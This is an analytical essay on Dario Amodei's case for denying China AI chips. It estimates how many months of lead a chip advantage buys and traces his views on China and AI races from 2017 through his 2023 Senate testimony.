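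If China got millions of chips, Amodei expected a "bipolar" world in which both the United States and China had powerful AI. He didn't think this balance would be stable, because China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses, and its huge industrial base might then help it take the lead in everything. If China couldn't get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, with powerful AI only in the United States and allied countries. Since AI can help build better AI, these countries might then make a temporary lead last. He called well-enforced export controls the only thing that could stop China from getting millions of chips.

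Amodei and Pottinger had already given a similar reason for urgency. They expected gains in AI to compound, so whoever advanced most over the next four years would be much stronger in the decades that followed.

The contrast between one power and two is too sharp, because it depends on whether China passes a fixed number of chips. China already has by one measure analysts use, "H100-equivalents", which is the number of H100s that would do the same work at peak speed. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives two estimates of the country's total, about 2.7 million and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The first is a count of chips, including smuggled ones and those that Chinese companies rent from Western firms. The second is based on a guess at how much computing China's AI industry needs.

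Those chips belong to many companies, and American supply has grown too. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, found that Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of a single family of AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, roughly three-quarters of ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole of China. "Millions of chips" was a sensible threshold in early 2025, but the threshold rises every year. It makes more sense to look at the ratio between the two sides' chips and ask how much of a lead a given ratio provides.

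### How many months does a chip advantage buy?

Amodei supplied the means for a rough answer before the DeepSeek essay. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told senators that one could roughly measure an AI system's power by multiplying three things:

power = number of chips × speed of each chip × efficiency of the algorithms

The product of chip count, chip speed and algorithmic efficiency is often called effective compute. Amodei said the number of chips in a training run was growing by two to five times a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was roughly doubling every year. Multiplying the low ends of these ranges gives growth of about 5.7 times a year (2 × √2 × 2), and multiplying the high ends gives 20 times (5 × 2 × 2).

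Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's chips but is otherwise equal, and its effective compute grows at the same rate. It reaches the leader's current level once its effective compute has grown tenfold. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, this takes ln 10 / ln *g* years, which is about 16 months if *g* is 5.7 and 9 months if *g* is 20. Amodei didn't do this calculation in his testimony. It uses his figures and depends on his formula being right.

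More recent growth rates lead to a similar result. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, which covers both the number of chips and their speed. For algorithms, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects several estimates of around threefold a year. It also lists Amodei's fourfold figure, but that seems to include better hardware, so using it here would count hardware twice. Multiplying five by three gives 15-fold growth a year, which puts the rival with a tenth of the chips about 10 months behind.

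Training runs can't grow that fast forever, since Epoch AI also finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5 times a year. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate, effective compute would grow about 7.5 times a year and the delay would lengthen to 14 months.

The table shows how many months the rival would trail the leader at different chip ratios. The last column assumes that distillation (training on the outputs of the leader's models) makes the rival's chips three times as productive. Neither Amodei nor Epoch AI gives these figures, which are simple arithmetic on the growth rates above.

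| Rival's chips, as a share of the leader's | 5.7x a year (Amodei's low figures) | 15x a year (current estimates) | 20x a year (Amodei's high figures) | 15x a year, with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 8 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| One tenth | 16 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| One twenty-fifth | 22 | 14 | 13 | 9 |
| One fiftieth | 27 | 17 | 16 | 12 |
| One hundredth | 32 | 20 | 18 | 16 |

The delay grows much more slowly than the chip gap. Cutting a rival from a tenth of the leader's chips to a hundredth only doubles its delay, so very long leads are hard to get. In February 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months making its systems safe. If growth is 15 times a year, a two-year lead needs a chip advantage of 225 to one. Even at the slowest growth rate he gives, it needs 32 to one.

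Faster progress also shortens the delay. If effective compute grew a hundredfold each year, a tenfold chip advantage would be worth only six months.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, makes a stronger claim for chips. It argues that a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and so discover better algorithms, and that this will matter more as AI takes over the research. If so, the rival grows more slowly than the leader, and its delay gets longer every year. This compounding is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it. It says that closing the loopholes might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and cites an estimate that America would then have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Under the simple formula, that ratio gives a lead of 17 months at the slowest growth rate and about 10 or 11 months at the faster ones. Only the bottom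 half of Anthropic's range is therefore reachable without compounding.

The formula also treats each country as one laboratory, but American companies compete with one another for chips and use many of them to serve customers. A national ratio may therefore be a poor guide to the largest training runs.

Amodei gave figures for one company, DeepSeek, that allow a rough check. He guessed that the major American developers had two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek's reported 50,000, which should have put DeepSeek between 3 and 8 months behind. He thought V3 was close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. By these figures, DeepSeek was a little further behind than the chip gap explains, so chips were probably not its only handicap.

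### Smuggled, stockpiled and rented chips

In January 2025, Amodei responded to the smuggling objection by saying that the controls were not designed to stop a few tens of thousands of chips. Smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade, he wrote, but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and a million chips might also be hard to move physically.

Later estimates of smuggling are less reassuring. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all China's compute. Amodei valued DeepSeek's 50,000 chips at around $1 billion. At that price, Epoch's median is worth about $13 billion. Newer chips provide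 more computing power per dollar, so the true value may be lower, but it is at least near the amount he thought would be hard to hide. In his July 2026 letter, he called the smuggling "rampant".

Yet smuggling on this scale has a limited effect on the lead. If China lost a third of its compute, the American advantage would grow by half, which at a growth rate of 15 times a year would add just under two months to the lead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* also considers it unlikely that smuggling could supply the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap with the largest American companies. Enforcement is still worthwhile, but it won't extend the lead from months to years.

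Buyers can also stock up before a ban. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rules and sold it to China until the government closed the gap a year later. Nvidia then sold China the weaker H20, which Epoch AI estimates made up about 13% of the company's AI computing sales between February 2024 and April 2025. Amodei saw DeepSeek's mixture of chips as proof that the government was closing loopholes, since otherwise DeepSeek would have had only H100s. That reading is generous, because the same mixture shows that Nvidia twice found a chip it could legally sell to China.

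Stockpiles quickly become less important, though. The computing power of new chips sold grows 2.5 times a year, so a stockpile equal to 10% of a quarter's sales equals only 4% a year later and less than 2% after two years. China can't rely on old purchases for long, provided that the next loophole closes sooner than the last one did.

The objection that Chinese companies can rent chips abroad is harder to dismiss. *2028* cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. Amodei and Pottinger had warned about Chinese shell companies setting up data centres abroad, and wanted countries to receive chips only if they met security standards and agreed not to help China's AI efforts.

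Amodei was less worried about Chinese companies renting chips from Western ones than about their owning them. He told ChinaTalk that the owner of a data centre could cut off a tenant immediately, whereas a company that owned chips could use them to make one model after another. But a tenant keeps any model it has already trained, and he agreed that somebody would eventually have to stop such renting, at least at scale. The American rule of November 2026 is an attempt to do so.

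### Can China do more with less?

Another objection is that scarcity makes engineers inventive. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because Chinese engineers were learning to use limited computing resources more efficiently.

Amodei didn't accept that the controls had caused DeepSeek's innovations. He argued that the company had spent about as much as its American competitors, and he attributed the innovations to its very talented engineers. He also expected American laboratories to adopt any of its methods that they hadn't already found. If both sides use a trick that doubles efficiency, the ratio between them stays the same, and the side with more chips still has the better model. This is correct as long as both sides learn the trick. A company that kept its discovery secret could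 gain on a rival with more chips. This increasingly applies to American laboratories too, because they publish less than they used to.

Amodei's reply is weaker against the advantage of coming second. A follower already knows that something is possible and often has a good idea of how the leader did it. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the cost of matching an earlier model falls much faster than the usual estimate of threefold per year. One commenter found a 16- to 26-fold annual drop reasonable for benchmark scores but thought such figures overstate real progress.

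A rival with a tenth of the chips would be about six months behind if its compute still grows fivefold each year and the compute needed to catch up falls 16-fold a year. If the compute needed falls 60-fold instead, the rival would be about five months behind. These estimates already include some distillation, so its effect shouldn't be added again.

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. American companies routinely do this with their own models, but their terms of service forbid competitors to do it. Anthropic's *2028* accuses Chinese laboratories of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models.

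In his July 2026 letter, Amodei concedes that distillation takes much less compute than training from scratch, that it lets China partly evade the chip controls, and that it can bring China's best models to "within a few months of the US frontier". At his 2023 growth rates, a threefold saving in compute would cut the lag of a rival with a tenth of the chips from 16 months to about 8, or from 9 months to about 5. The factor of three is only an illustration, since nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much compute distillation saves at the frontier.

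He also writes that distillation can't produce models equal or superior to American ones. That is roughly right for distillation alone, because there is nothing to copy until the stronger model exists. For the same reason, the zero in the table is unrealistic. But a Chinese laboratory could use distillation to catch up with fewer chips and use the ones it saved for its own research. A developer can protect itself by keeping a model private, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, but it then loses most of the customers whose revenue funds the next model.

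Amodei says chip controls alone can no longer produce more than a short lead. His remedy is a government crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

### Does denying chips help Huawei?

Chinese companies could also replace American chips with their own, the most advanced of which are in Huawei's Ascend series. Amodei and Pottinger called these substantially less capable than Nvidia's best and pointed out that there was no notable cluster of them outside China. They also quoted ASML's chief executive, who said the restrictions on equipment would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West in making high-end chips.

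Figures published since then mostly support them. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Huawei's output will be about 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026, falling to 2% in 2027. It assumes that Huawei makes two million AI chips in the first year and four million in the second, an assumption it describes as very generous. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, David Feith (2026) put Huawei's output at 1–2% of America's. Feith worked on technology policy at the National Security Council and supports the controls, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the estimates he cites would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the opposite view to be right.

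Nvidia argues that denying China its chips will strengthen Huawei in the longer term. Every chip Nvidia can't sell there is a potential order for Huawei, which then has more money and customers to help it improve its products. The Washington Examiner's *America won't win the AI race by ceding markets* makes a similar case, and says China sped up its push for self-sufficiency after the 2022 controls. Nvidia has a great deal of money at stake, but the logic is sound, because protected markets have helped many companies grow.

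Amodei accepts much of Nvidia's argument. When ChinaTalk put it to him, he said that China would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years. But he expected the critical period to fall in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest, which made a date 10 years away "almost irrelevant". His case against Nvidia therefore depends on his forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. The controls are worth having if it arrives in 2028, even if they make Huawei stronger in 2037, but if it arrives in 2040, they may have helped to build the competitor that the coalition will then face.

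The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also offers a reply that doesn't depend on his forecast. It argues that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so American chips would add to China's total and replace very little. Beijing could still guarantee orders for Huawei by telling companies to buy Chinese. In 2026, Washington was willing to sell Nvidia's H200s to China, but Beijing was reluctant to let them in. Huawei therefore kept its protection, which fits this prediction well. It is harder to know what Beijing would have done if the United States had never imposed controls.

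Feith adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls to push it. This suggests that selling China American chips wouldn't have made it content to depend on them, and also that China is good at catching up when it has enough time.

### The gap in 2026

The measured gap between American and Chinese models is at the short end of these calculations. In May 2026, *2028* put American models "at least several months ahead". In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight models, led by GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's comparison covers only one skill and leaves out models that either side has kept private, but it agrees with Amodei's "few months".

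If effective compute grows 15 times a year, a lag of six to seven months corresponds to only a four- or fivefold advantage in effective compute. For a rival with a tenth of the chips and a threefold gain from distillation, the formula gives a lag of about five months, close to the measured gap. That doesn't confirm much, since the threefold gain is an assumption and several other combinations of chip share and distillation gain would fit just as well.

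One of them does not depend on export controls. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories were short of money as well as chips. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent around $80 billion in 2025 alone. If chip supply were proportional to spending, that difference would by itself produce a lead of about seven months.

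Alibaba might spend more if it could buy better chips, so the controls may explain part of the difference in spending. But Amodei was probably wrong to call them the only thing that could keep China from getting millions of chips. Some of the American lead would exist without them, and we can't infer how much from the size of the gap.

The effect of the controls should be clearer if the chip gap widens. The Institute for Progress estimates that with no exports and no smuggling, America would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. At current growth rates, that ratio would give America a lead of roughly 13 to 17 months, or 9 to 12 if distillation continues, and renting would reduce the lead further. A two-year lead would require a ratio of several hundred to one, much slower growth, or the compounding that Anthropic expects.

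On this evidence, denying chips can plausibly give the coalition a lead of about a year in model quality if it has at least ten times as many chips and closes most of the loopholes. With the loopholes open, the lead is closer to six months. Either lead would be useful in an emergency, but even a year leaves little time for the patient diplomacy that the entente strategy needs.

Chips also determine how many copies of a model a country can run, and this advantage doesn't shrink to a matter of months. In the LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one commenter objected that China could steal the first powerful models almost immediately. Another suggested that it would still lack the chips to run them on a competitive scale. If the coalition could run 50 million copies of a model as capable as a Nobel laureate, a rival that stole the weights but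 had a tenth of the chips could run about 5 million. This is a better argument for denying chips than the lead in model quality, and it fits Amodei's interest in military superiority. But 5 million copies could still do a great deal of weapons research, and a government that had them might see little reason to accept the coalition's terms.

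## What did Amodei say about China and AI races before 2023?

The case for denying China chips relies on claims about both computing power and China. Amodei was publishing on computing power by 2018, while at OpenAI, but his early statements about China are much harder to find. In a long 2017 interview, China came up only once, in a question that he answered in five words.

Amodei's statements from before 2023 are better evidence of his views at the time than his recollections in 2025. By then he was campaigning for export controls, and anyone doing that would tend to see their past as leading up to it. Other people's accounts are also useful, but they reflect what the writer found interesting.

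### Baidu and its sixteen graphics cards

At Baidu, Amodei helped lead the project that produced Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system. When Wiblin (2017) asked him two years later, in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, how he got into the field, he didn't mention Baidu by name. He had learned from speech recognition that a system could be unreliable in ways that were hard to foresee. One trained on 10,000 hours of American speech would understand Americans perfectly but do terribly with a British or Indian accent, without giving any warning. He thought that machines with such failures needed safety research long before they became very intelligent.

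Deep Speech 2 was a tiny project by current standards. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", includes it among its examples. Training took about five days on 16 graphics cards and used roughly 2.6 × 10^19 operations. A single H100 at its peak speed could do that in about seven hours. The threshold that the American government set in 2025 for the most advanced models is nearly four million times higher.

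The cards were Nvidia Titan Xs, which anyone could buy in a shop. Withholding chips would have done little to slow a project of that size. Chip controls, which the entente strategy depends on, became useful only when training runs grew very large, so we can infer almost nothing from Amodei's silence about them in those years.

### The 2017 interview

Wiblin, then director of research at the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded the interview at OpenAI's office. The interview is the best early evidence of Amodei's views because he spoke at length and in his own words, years before he ran a company or lobbied for a policy.

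While listing places where a listener might work, Wiblin asked whether he had missed any, such as government projects, or "Anything in China?" Amodei replied, "Not that I'm aware of", and then named two research institutes, one in California and one in Oxford. This is weak evidence of his views on China, because the conversation had been about which groups worked on safety, and he was helping people find jobs. As a former Baidu employee, he can hardly have believed that China had no serious AI research. The Chinese government published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 that same month, so many Americans who later worried about China had not yet started to.

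He did worry about states in general. He said that even if researchers made AGI safe, somebody might deliberately use it for the wrong ends, whether a disturbed individual, an organisation, or a "nation state whose views are not aligned with humanity". This is an early form of the fear behind the entente strategy. But he did not name a country or say how it would be governed, so his description could apply to a democracy as well as an autocracy.

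Another part of the interview anticipates his later picture of powerful AI as millions of copies of a genius. He asked Wiblin to suppose that somebody built AGI tomorrow and made 100,000 copies, since it was software. He wondered whether they would scan everyone's brain and extend everyone's life within days, or just be more people to talk to. He guessed that machines could make things happen quite fast, but he thought nobody really knew. In 2017, though, he was asking what such minds would do for biology, not how they would affect the balance of power between countries.

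When Wiblin asked how to prevent an arms race in which everyone neglected safety, Amodei answered that laboratories should cooperate. He had known some of the founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, for a while. He said that people who are friends and work together have less to fear from one another and can settle their disagreements.

He had just put this into practice. He, two OpenAI colleagues and three DeepMind researchers had published a method for training an AI system on human preferences. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one, and the system learns from many such choices what people want. At the end of the interview, he even encouraged listeners to apply for jobs on DeepMind's safety team.

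Amodei could see that this might not work with many more organisations. He hoped that newcomers would cooperate too, once they saw how powerful AI was, but admitted that it was "not an easy thing". Friendship offers no protection against an organisation or government that refuses to cooperate, and he didn't suggest a way to deal with one. The entente strategy, which he proposed seven years later, is an attempt to do that. Someone could believe in both approaches, so his 2017 answer doesn't show that he would have rejected the strategy.

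Amodei's 2017 remarks about geopolitics are harder to reconcile with the entente strategy, which relies on democracies to use a great deal of power wisely. He was less sure then that they would. He told Wiblin that he used to argue for building AGI fairly soon, since the world was relatively peaceful, but that he had begun to doubt this over the previous year because of political instability in the West. When Wiblin mentioned North Korea's missiles, Amodei agreed that they were concerning but soon returned to the West. He wanted AGI to arrive in a stable political environment, under intelligent leaders with reasonable views.

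He was also unsure whether more time would make AGI safer. The hardest safety problems might be solvable only in the last couple of years before AGI, in which case slower progress would only delay the rush to solve them. This fits quite well with his later idea of using part of a national lead to work on safety, but nothing he told Wiblin suggests that he had thought of it in 2017.

In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, the blogger jefftk (2017) summarised a conversation the two had that month. He reported that Amodei thought the danger would be much higher if AGI needed only existing methods and a lot of scaling, because it would then arrive before researchers had learned to give machines complicated goals. By 2024 Amodei wanted the democracies to scale quickly. He still had the earlier worry, but he also saw a danger that somebody else would reach AGI first.

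### Computing power without a country

80,000 Hours' *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* lists six authors for "AI and Compute", with Amodei first. "AI and Compute" measured how much computation had gone into training well-known models, from AlexNet, a 2012 image recognition system, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind announced in 2017. The amount had risen 300,000-fold, or roughly tenfold a year. Faster chips explained part of the increase, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

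Amodei and his co-authors wrote that AI progress depends on algorithms, data and computing power, and that computing power depends on the number and speed of chips. He therefore had most of his formula for effective compute five years before he presented it to senators.

OpenAI's analysis did not discuss geography, however. It described chips as things that a laboratory buys and engineers connect together. It predicted that cost and physics would eventually slow the growth, but that the absolute limits were far off, since the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. It called for work on safety and malicious use to start immediately. An addendum suggested that policymakers consider more funding for academic research, because some of it was becoming expensive.

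Compute denial follows fairly easily from this analysis if you add the belief that a particular rival must not have powerful AI. Amodei and his co-authors didn't take that step in print, and we can't tell whether he had taken it privately. Compute denial also wasn't practical yet. They estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars. That would pay for perhaps a thousand chips, and in 2025 Amodei conceded that export controls couldn't stop a few tens of thousands of chips.

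It was also unclear whether computing power would continue to matter so much. In *AI and Compute*, a January 2022 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) judged that the growth rate OpenAI had described couldn't last long. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much computation as the 2012 system. That was only double the figure for AlphaGo Zero about three years earlier, whereas tenfold annual growth would have multiplied it by a thousand. Growth then continued at a slower rate, but nine months before the first countrywide chip controls, a well-informed person could still doubt that the country with the most chips would stay ahead.

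### A race clause with no enemy in it

OpenAI's April 2018 charter deals with races more directly. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, and to help that project instead. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

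Amodei was leading safety work at OpenAI at the time. But the charter has no named authors, so it is better evidence of what the company was willing to promise than of what he believed.

The promise is a clever solution to a race between two careful laboratories. When they are nearly level, each has a reason to cut corners, but that pressure eases if the one behind agrees to join the one in front. The promise doesn't help if the leader is careless or hostile. OpenAI would presumably have kept competing against such a leader, but the charter doesn't specify how, or what to do if the leader is a government. The entente strategy is meant for those cases.

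Two other commitments in OpenAI's charter bear on the entente strategy. OpenAI said it had to be on the cutting edge of AI because policy and safety advocacy alone wouldn't be enough, and the strategy extends this commitment from a company to a coalition of countries. OpenAI also promised to avoid uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power". The strategy is in some tension with that promise, because a coalition with robust military superiority would be one of the greatest concentrations of power in history. Whether it would break the promise depends on what "unduly" means. Amodei could reply that power is safer in several democracies than in one autocracy, but that is a judgement about governments that isn't in OpenAI's charter.

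### Why he left to found Anthropic

Amodei gave his account of the departure in March 2025, more than four years later, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said that in 2019 and 2020, he and the colleagues who became his co-founders were among the first to recognise the scaling laws. They measured these trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that the trends would continue for models that cost $10 billion. He said they first realised then that the models would probably have very serious consequences for national security.

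Amodei said that OpenAI's leaders generally agreed with him about scaling, but that he left because he didn't think they took its consequences seriously enough. The models were unpredictable and difficult to control. He also worried about how individuals and nation-states would use them and what would happen when companies deployed them.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives a slightly different account, in which researchers left OpenAI because its pace of progress alarmed them. The two accounts can both be true, but Amodei had done as much as anyone to produce that progress, and he describes the complaint as being about how responsibly the company was handling it.

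When Amodei explained in 2025 why he had founded Anthropic, he didn't include China among his reasons. This omission is more informative than his silence in 2017 because he had a strong incentive to mention China. He was speaking to a foreign policy audience, and later in the same conversation he argued that export controls on China were essential. I therefore think it's unlikely that China was a main motive, though he may already have been worried about it.

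Amodei may also be imprecise about when he and his colleagues first saw the national security danger, since he warned Wiblin about nation states misusing AGI in 2017, two years before the period he gives. Perhaps the danger seemed distant until he had measurements to extrapolate from. He may also be remembering a gradual change of mind as a single moment, as people often do.

In the same conversation, Amodei said he had been a big supporter of export controls "for several years, even before DeepSeek came out" (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). His Senate testimony of July 2023, 20 months earlier, confirms that he supported them before DeepSeek's success. But "several years" somewhat overstates the time unless he had also backed controls before that testimony, and neither the 2017 interview nor the 2018 analysis mentions export controls.

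He also told the Council about an early decision at Anthropic that concerned a race between companies. Anthropic had a first version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but held it back for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was and didn't want to "kick off a race". Amodei thought the delay had real commercial costs. It didn't prevent the race, which began with ChatGPT's release. The episode is a good example of how little one careful competitor can achieve by waiting, though Amodei didn't tell the Council that it had taught him anything about China.

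| Date | Record | Kind of evidence | What it contains about China |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Interview with Wiblin | Amodei's own words at the time | One short reply, about places to work |
| July 2017 | Blog post by jefftk | Another person's summary at the time | Nothing |
| 2018 | "AI and Compute", from OpenAI | Joint work at the time, with Amodei as one of six authors | Nothing, apart from Baidu's system as a data point |
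| 2018 | Charter of OpenAI | Company statement at the time, with no named authors | Nothing |
| March 2025 | Talk at the Council on Foreign Relations | Amodei's later recollection | Nothing among his reasons for founding Anthropic; a claim to have backed export controls for several years |

Washington was already worried about China when Anthropic started. In 2021, according to Transformer, a national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". Amodei could have adopted that argument, and he may have agreed with it, but these records are too thin to show whether he did.

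### A careful company and a democratic country

The early record does contain an argument with the same form as the entente strategy. Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI as an institution believed you had to be at the forefront of AI to work on its safety, and that being there made it easier to build safety into the final system. A company that accepts this reasons roughly as follows:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not we do.
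2. Whoever is at the frontier will have the most influence over how it turns out.
3. We are more careful than the people who would otherwise be there.
4. So we should be at the frontier.

Much of the case for the entente strategy is the same argument, with "democratic" in place of "careful" and a coalition of countries in place of the company. Amodei had therefore been familiar with this kind of reasoning for years before he applied it to countries. That makes the strategy less surprising, though it doesn't show when he first made the connection.

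The weakness of both versions is that the people making the argument decide for themselves that they are the careful ones. OpenAI used the argument to justify being on the cutting edge. Amodei then concluded that OpenAI's leaders weren't careful enough and started a second company at the frontier, so the same argument now justified two competitors. A third group could use it against Anthropic. Chinese officials can also use it if they believe their government is more stable or responsible than the American one.

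Another shared problem is that entering a race can make it more dangerous. Suppose four careless companies are equally likely to build powerful AI first, and whichever does so has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If a fifth company joins with the same chance of winning but only a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the overall risk falls from 20% to 18%. But if the extra competition raises every company's chance of causing a disaster by a ninth or more, the improvement disappears.

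A coalition with a single rival can make a bigger difference. If the coalition stays out, the rival is certain to win, with the same 20% chance of disaster. If the coalition competes, it has a 90% chance of winning, and its victory carries a 10% chance of disaster. Competing therefore lowers the overall danger from 20% to 11%, and the competition would have to raise everyone's risk by more than 80% to cancel out this benefit. On these numbers the argument is much stronger for a country than for a company, because the country is one of two contestants rather than one of five. But these numbers are for a choice between entering the race and staying out, and the United States was already in the lead in 2024. It was deciding how hard to compete, and competing a bit harder changes the likely winner by less than these numbers suggest.

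The most important difference is that a government can forbid the sale of chips to its rivals, while a company can't. Anthropic can try to buy more chips than OpenAI, but it can't stop OpenAI from buying them. This difference changes the argument for racing. A company justifies building something dangerous by saying that its rivals will do so regardless. A coalition that can stop China from building powerful AI has less need to hurry, and it can't claim both that China will get there anyway and that export controls will prevent it.

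Amodei could answer that the controls only delay China, so the coalition still has to be ready when the delay ends. That answer makes the argument consistent, but it leaves open how much of the delay the coalition should spend on safety.

Companies also have ways out of a race that countries lack. American laboratories share a government that could impose the same safety rules on all of them, so "our rivals will do it anyway" is a weaker excuse for a company that could ask for such rules. No authority can impose rules on both the United States and China. A company can also stop competing and help a rival, as OpenAI promised to do in its charter, and its employees can move to a rival they trust more. Amodei and his co-founders did something similar when they left OpenAI. A country can't merge with its rival, and it is unlikely to encourage researchers to join the other side's laboratories.

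The means of influence differ too. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy, which ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous models, and that others followed within months. Companies competing for the same staff and customers have reason to copy one another's good behaviour. The entente strategy relies much more on its carrot and stick than on setting an example.

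In 2017 Amodei distinguished accidents, in which AI does harm because its makers got something wrong, from misuse, in which AI works as intended for somebody with bad aims. A careful company mainly reduces the risk of accidents, while a democratic coalition is supposed to reduce the risk of misuse. Democracy and caution don't always go together, since a democracy can be reckless with a new technology and a cautious laboratory can work under an autocrat. Putting democracies in front therefore makes an accident less likely only if they use their lead to be careful, or if their companies would have been more careful than China's anyway.

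## What did Amodei tell the Senate in July 2023?

On 25 July 2023, Amodei made the argument for staying at the frontier, both for a careful company and for a country, to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The hearing was on how to regulate AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer science professor, also testified. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley was the senior Republican.

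Amodei submitted a six-page written statement. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), also contains the shorter speech he read aloud and his answers to the senators. The speech shows what he kept when time was short, and the answers show how he responded to questions about China.

### Why build it at all?

Near the start of his written statement, Amodei asked why anyone who thought AI so dangerous would develop it, and he gave three reasons. First, AI could bring profound benefits, from faster treatments for cancer to cheaper energy. Second, if the United States gave up the technology, it would hand the power, risks and moral dilemmas to "adversaries who do not share our values". Third, the best protection against powerful AI often requires powerful AI, so a company at the frontier is well placed to develop safety techniques and warn others.

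The last of these is the careful-company argument he had described in 2017. The argument about adversaries was new. In 2017 he worried that a hostile state might misuse AGI, but he didn't offer that as a reason for Americans to build it.

It is an argument against giving up AI altogether, and it doesn't establish how fast to develop it. A country with a long lead could slow down considerably without giving anything up. The argument also assumes that the adversaries would develop AI on their own. Russell told the senators that Chinese groups had mostly been building "copycat systems". If he was right, an American halt would have slowed them too.

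Amodei didn't name the adversaries, but China was the only plausible candidate. Russell said at the hearing that no other country was at the level of the United States, Britain and China, and that Russia had lost its experts.

Amodei left this argument out of his speech. He told the senators that he would not have founded Anthropic if he didn't believe AI's benefits could outweigh its risks, and he spent much of his time on biological weapons. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months to find out whether AI models could supply the specialist knowledge that an attacker can't get from Google or textbooks. Existing models could fill in some of the missing steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei expected a substantial risk that models would be able to fill in all of them within two to three years.

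When Amodei warned of "extraordinarily grave threats to US national security", he mostly meant that many more people would be able to carry out a biological attack. In six pages, he wrote one sentence about the balance of power between nations, saying that rapid gains in science and engineering could change it.

### Three recommendations and some breathing room

Amodei's first recommendation was to secure the AI supply chain, so that the United States could keep its lead and keep the technology from "bad actors". He listed three parts of the chain: the equipment for making chips, the chips themselves, and the trained models on the servers of companies like his. He noted that several governments had already taken steps, as the United States had with its October 2022 controls.

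Because he included trained models, his proposal would have put obligations on Anthropic too. He wrote that thieves could in effect "export" a model by copying it, and that the law should hold frontier companies to strict cybersecurity standards. He also told the senators that a company running its own model can watch for misuse, cut off a user or change what the model will do, but loses these controls once anyone can download the model. He wasn't sure he objected to the open models released so far, but thought that larger ones were heading down "a very dangerous path".

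Amodei never defined "bad actors", a phrase that covers very different people. In his written statement it follows the passage on biology, where he warns that such actors could build their own AI, steal it or adapt an open model. When Hawley questioned him, he spoke of "some state actor or criminal or rogue organization". A terrorist group might steal or download a finished model, but it won't buy a lithography machine to make its own chips, so restricting those machines makes sense mainly against states. Amodei's use of one phrase for all these actors obscures the fact that the biological threat is a good reason to guard models but a much weaker one for denying a country the means to make chips.

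Amodei's second recommendation was compulsory testing. Four days before the hearing, seven companies including Anthropic had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Amodei wanted Congress to require every new model to pass a set of tests before release. Developers would also test models at regular checkpoints during training, so that they could deal with a dangerous ability before training went too far. He gave priority to national security risks in areas such as biology, but said the same system could later check whether models could escape human control.

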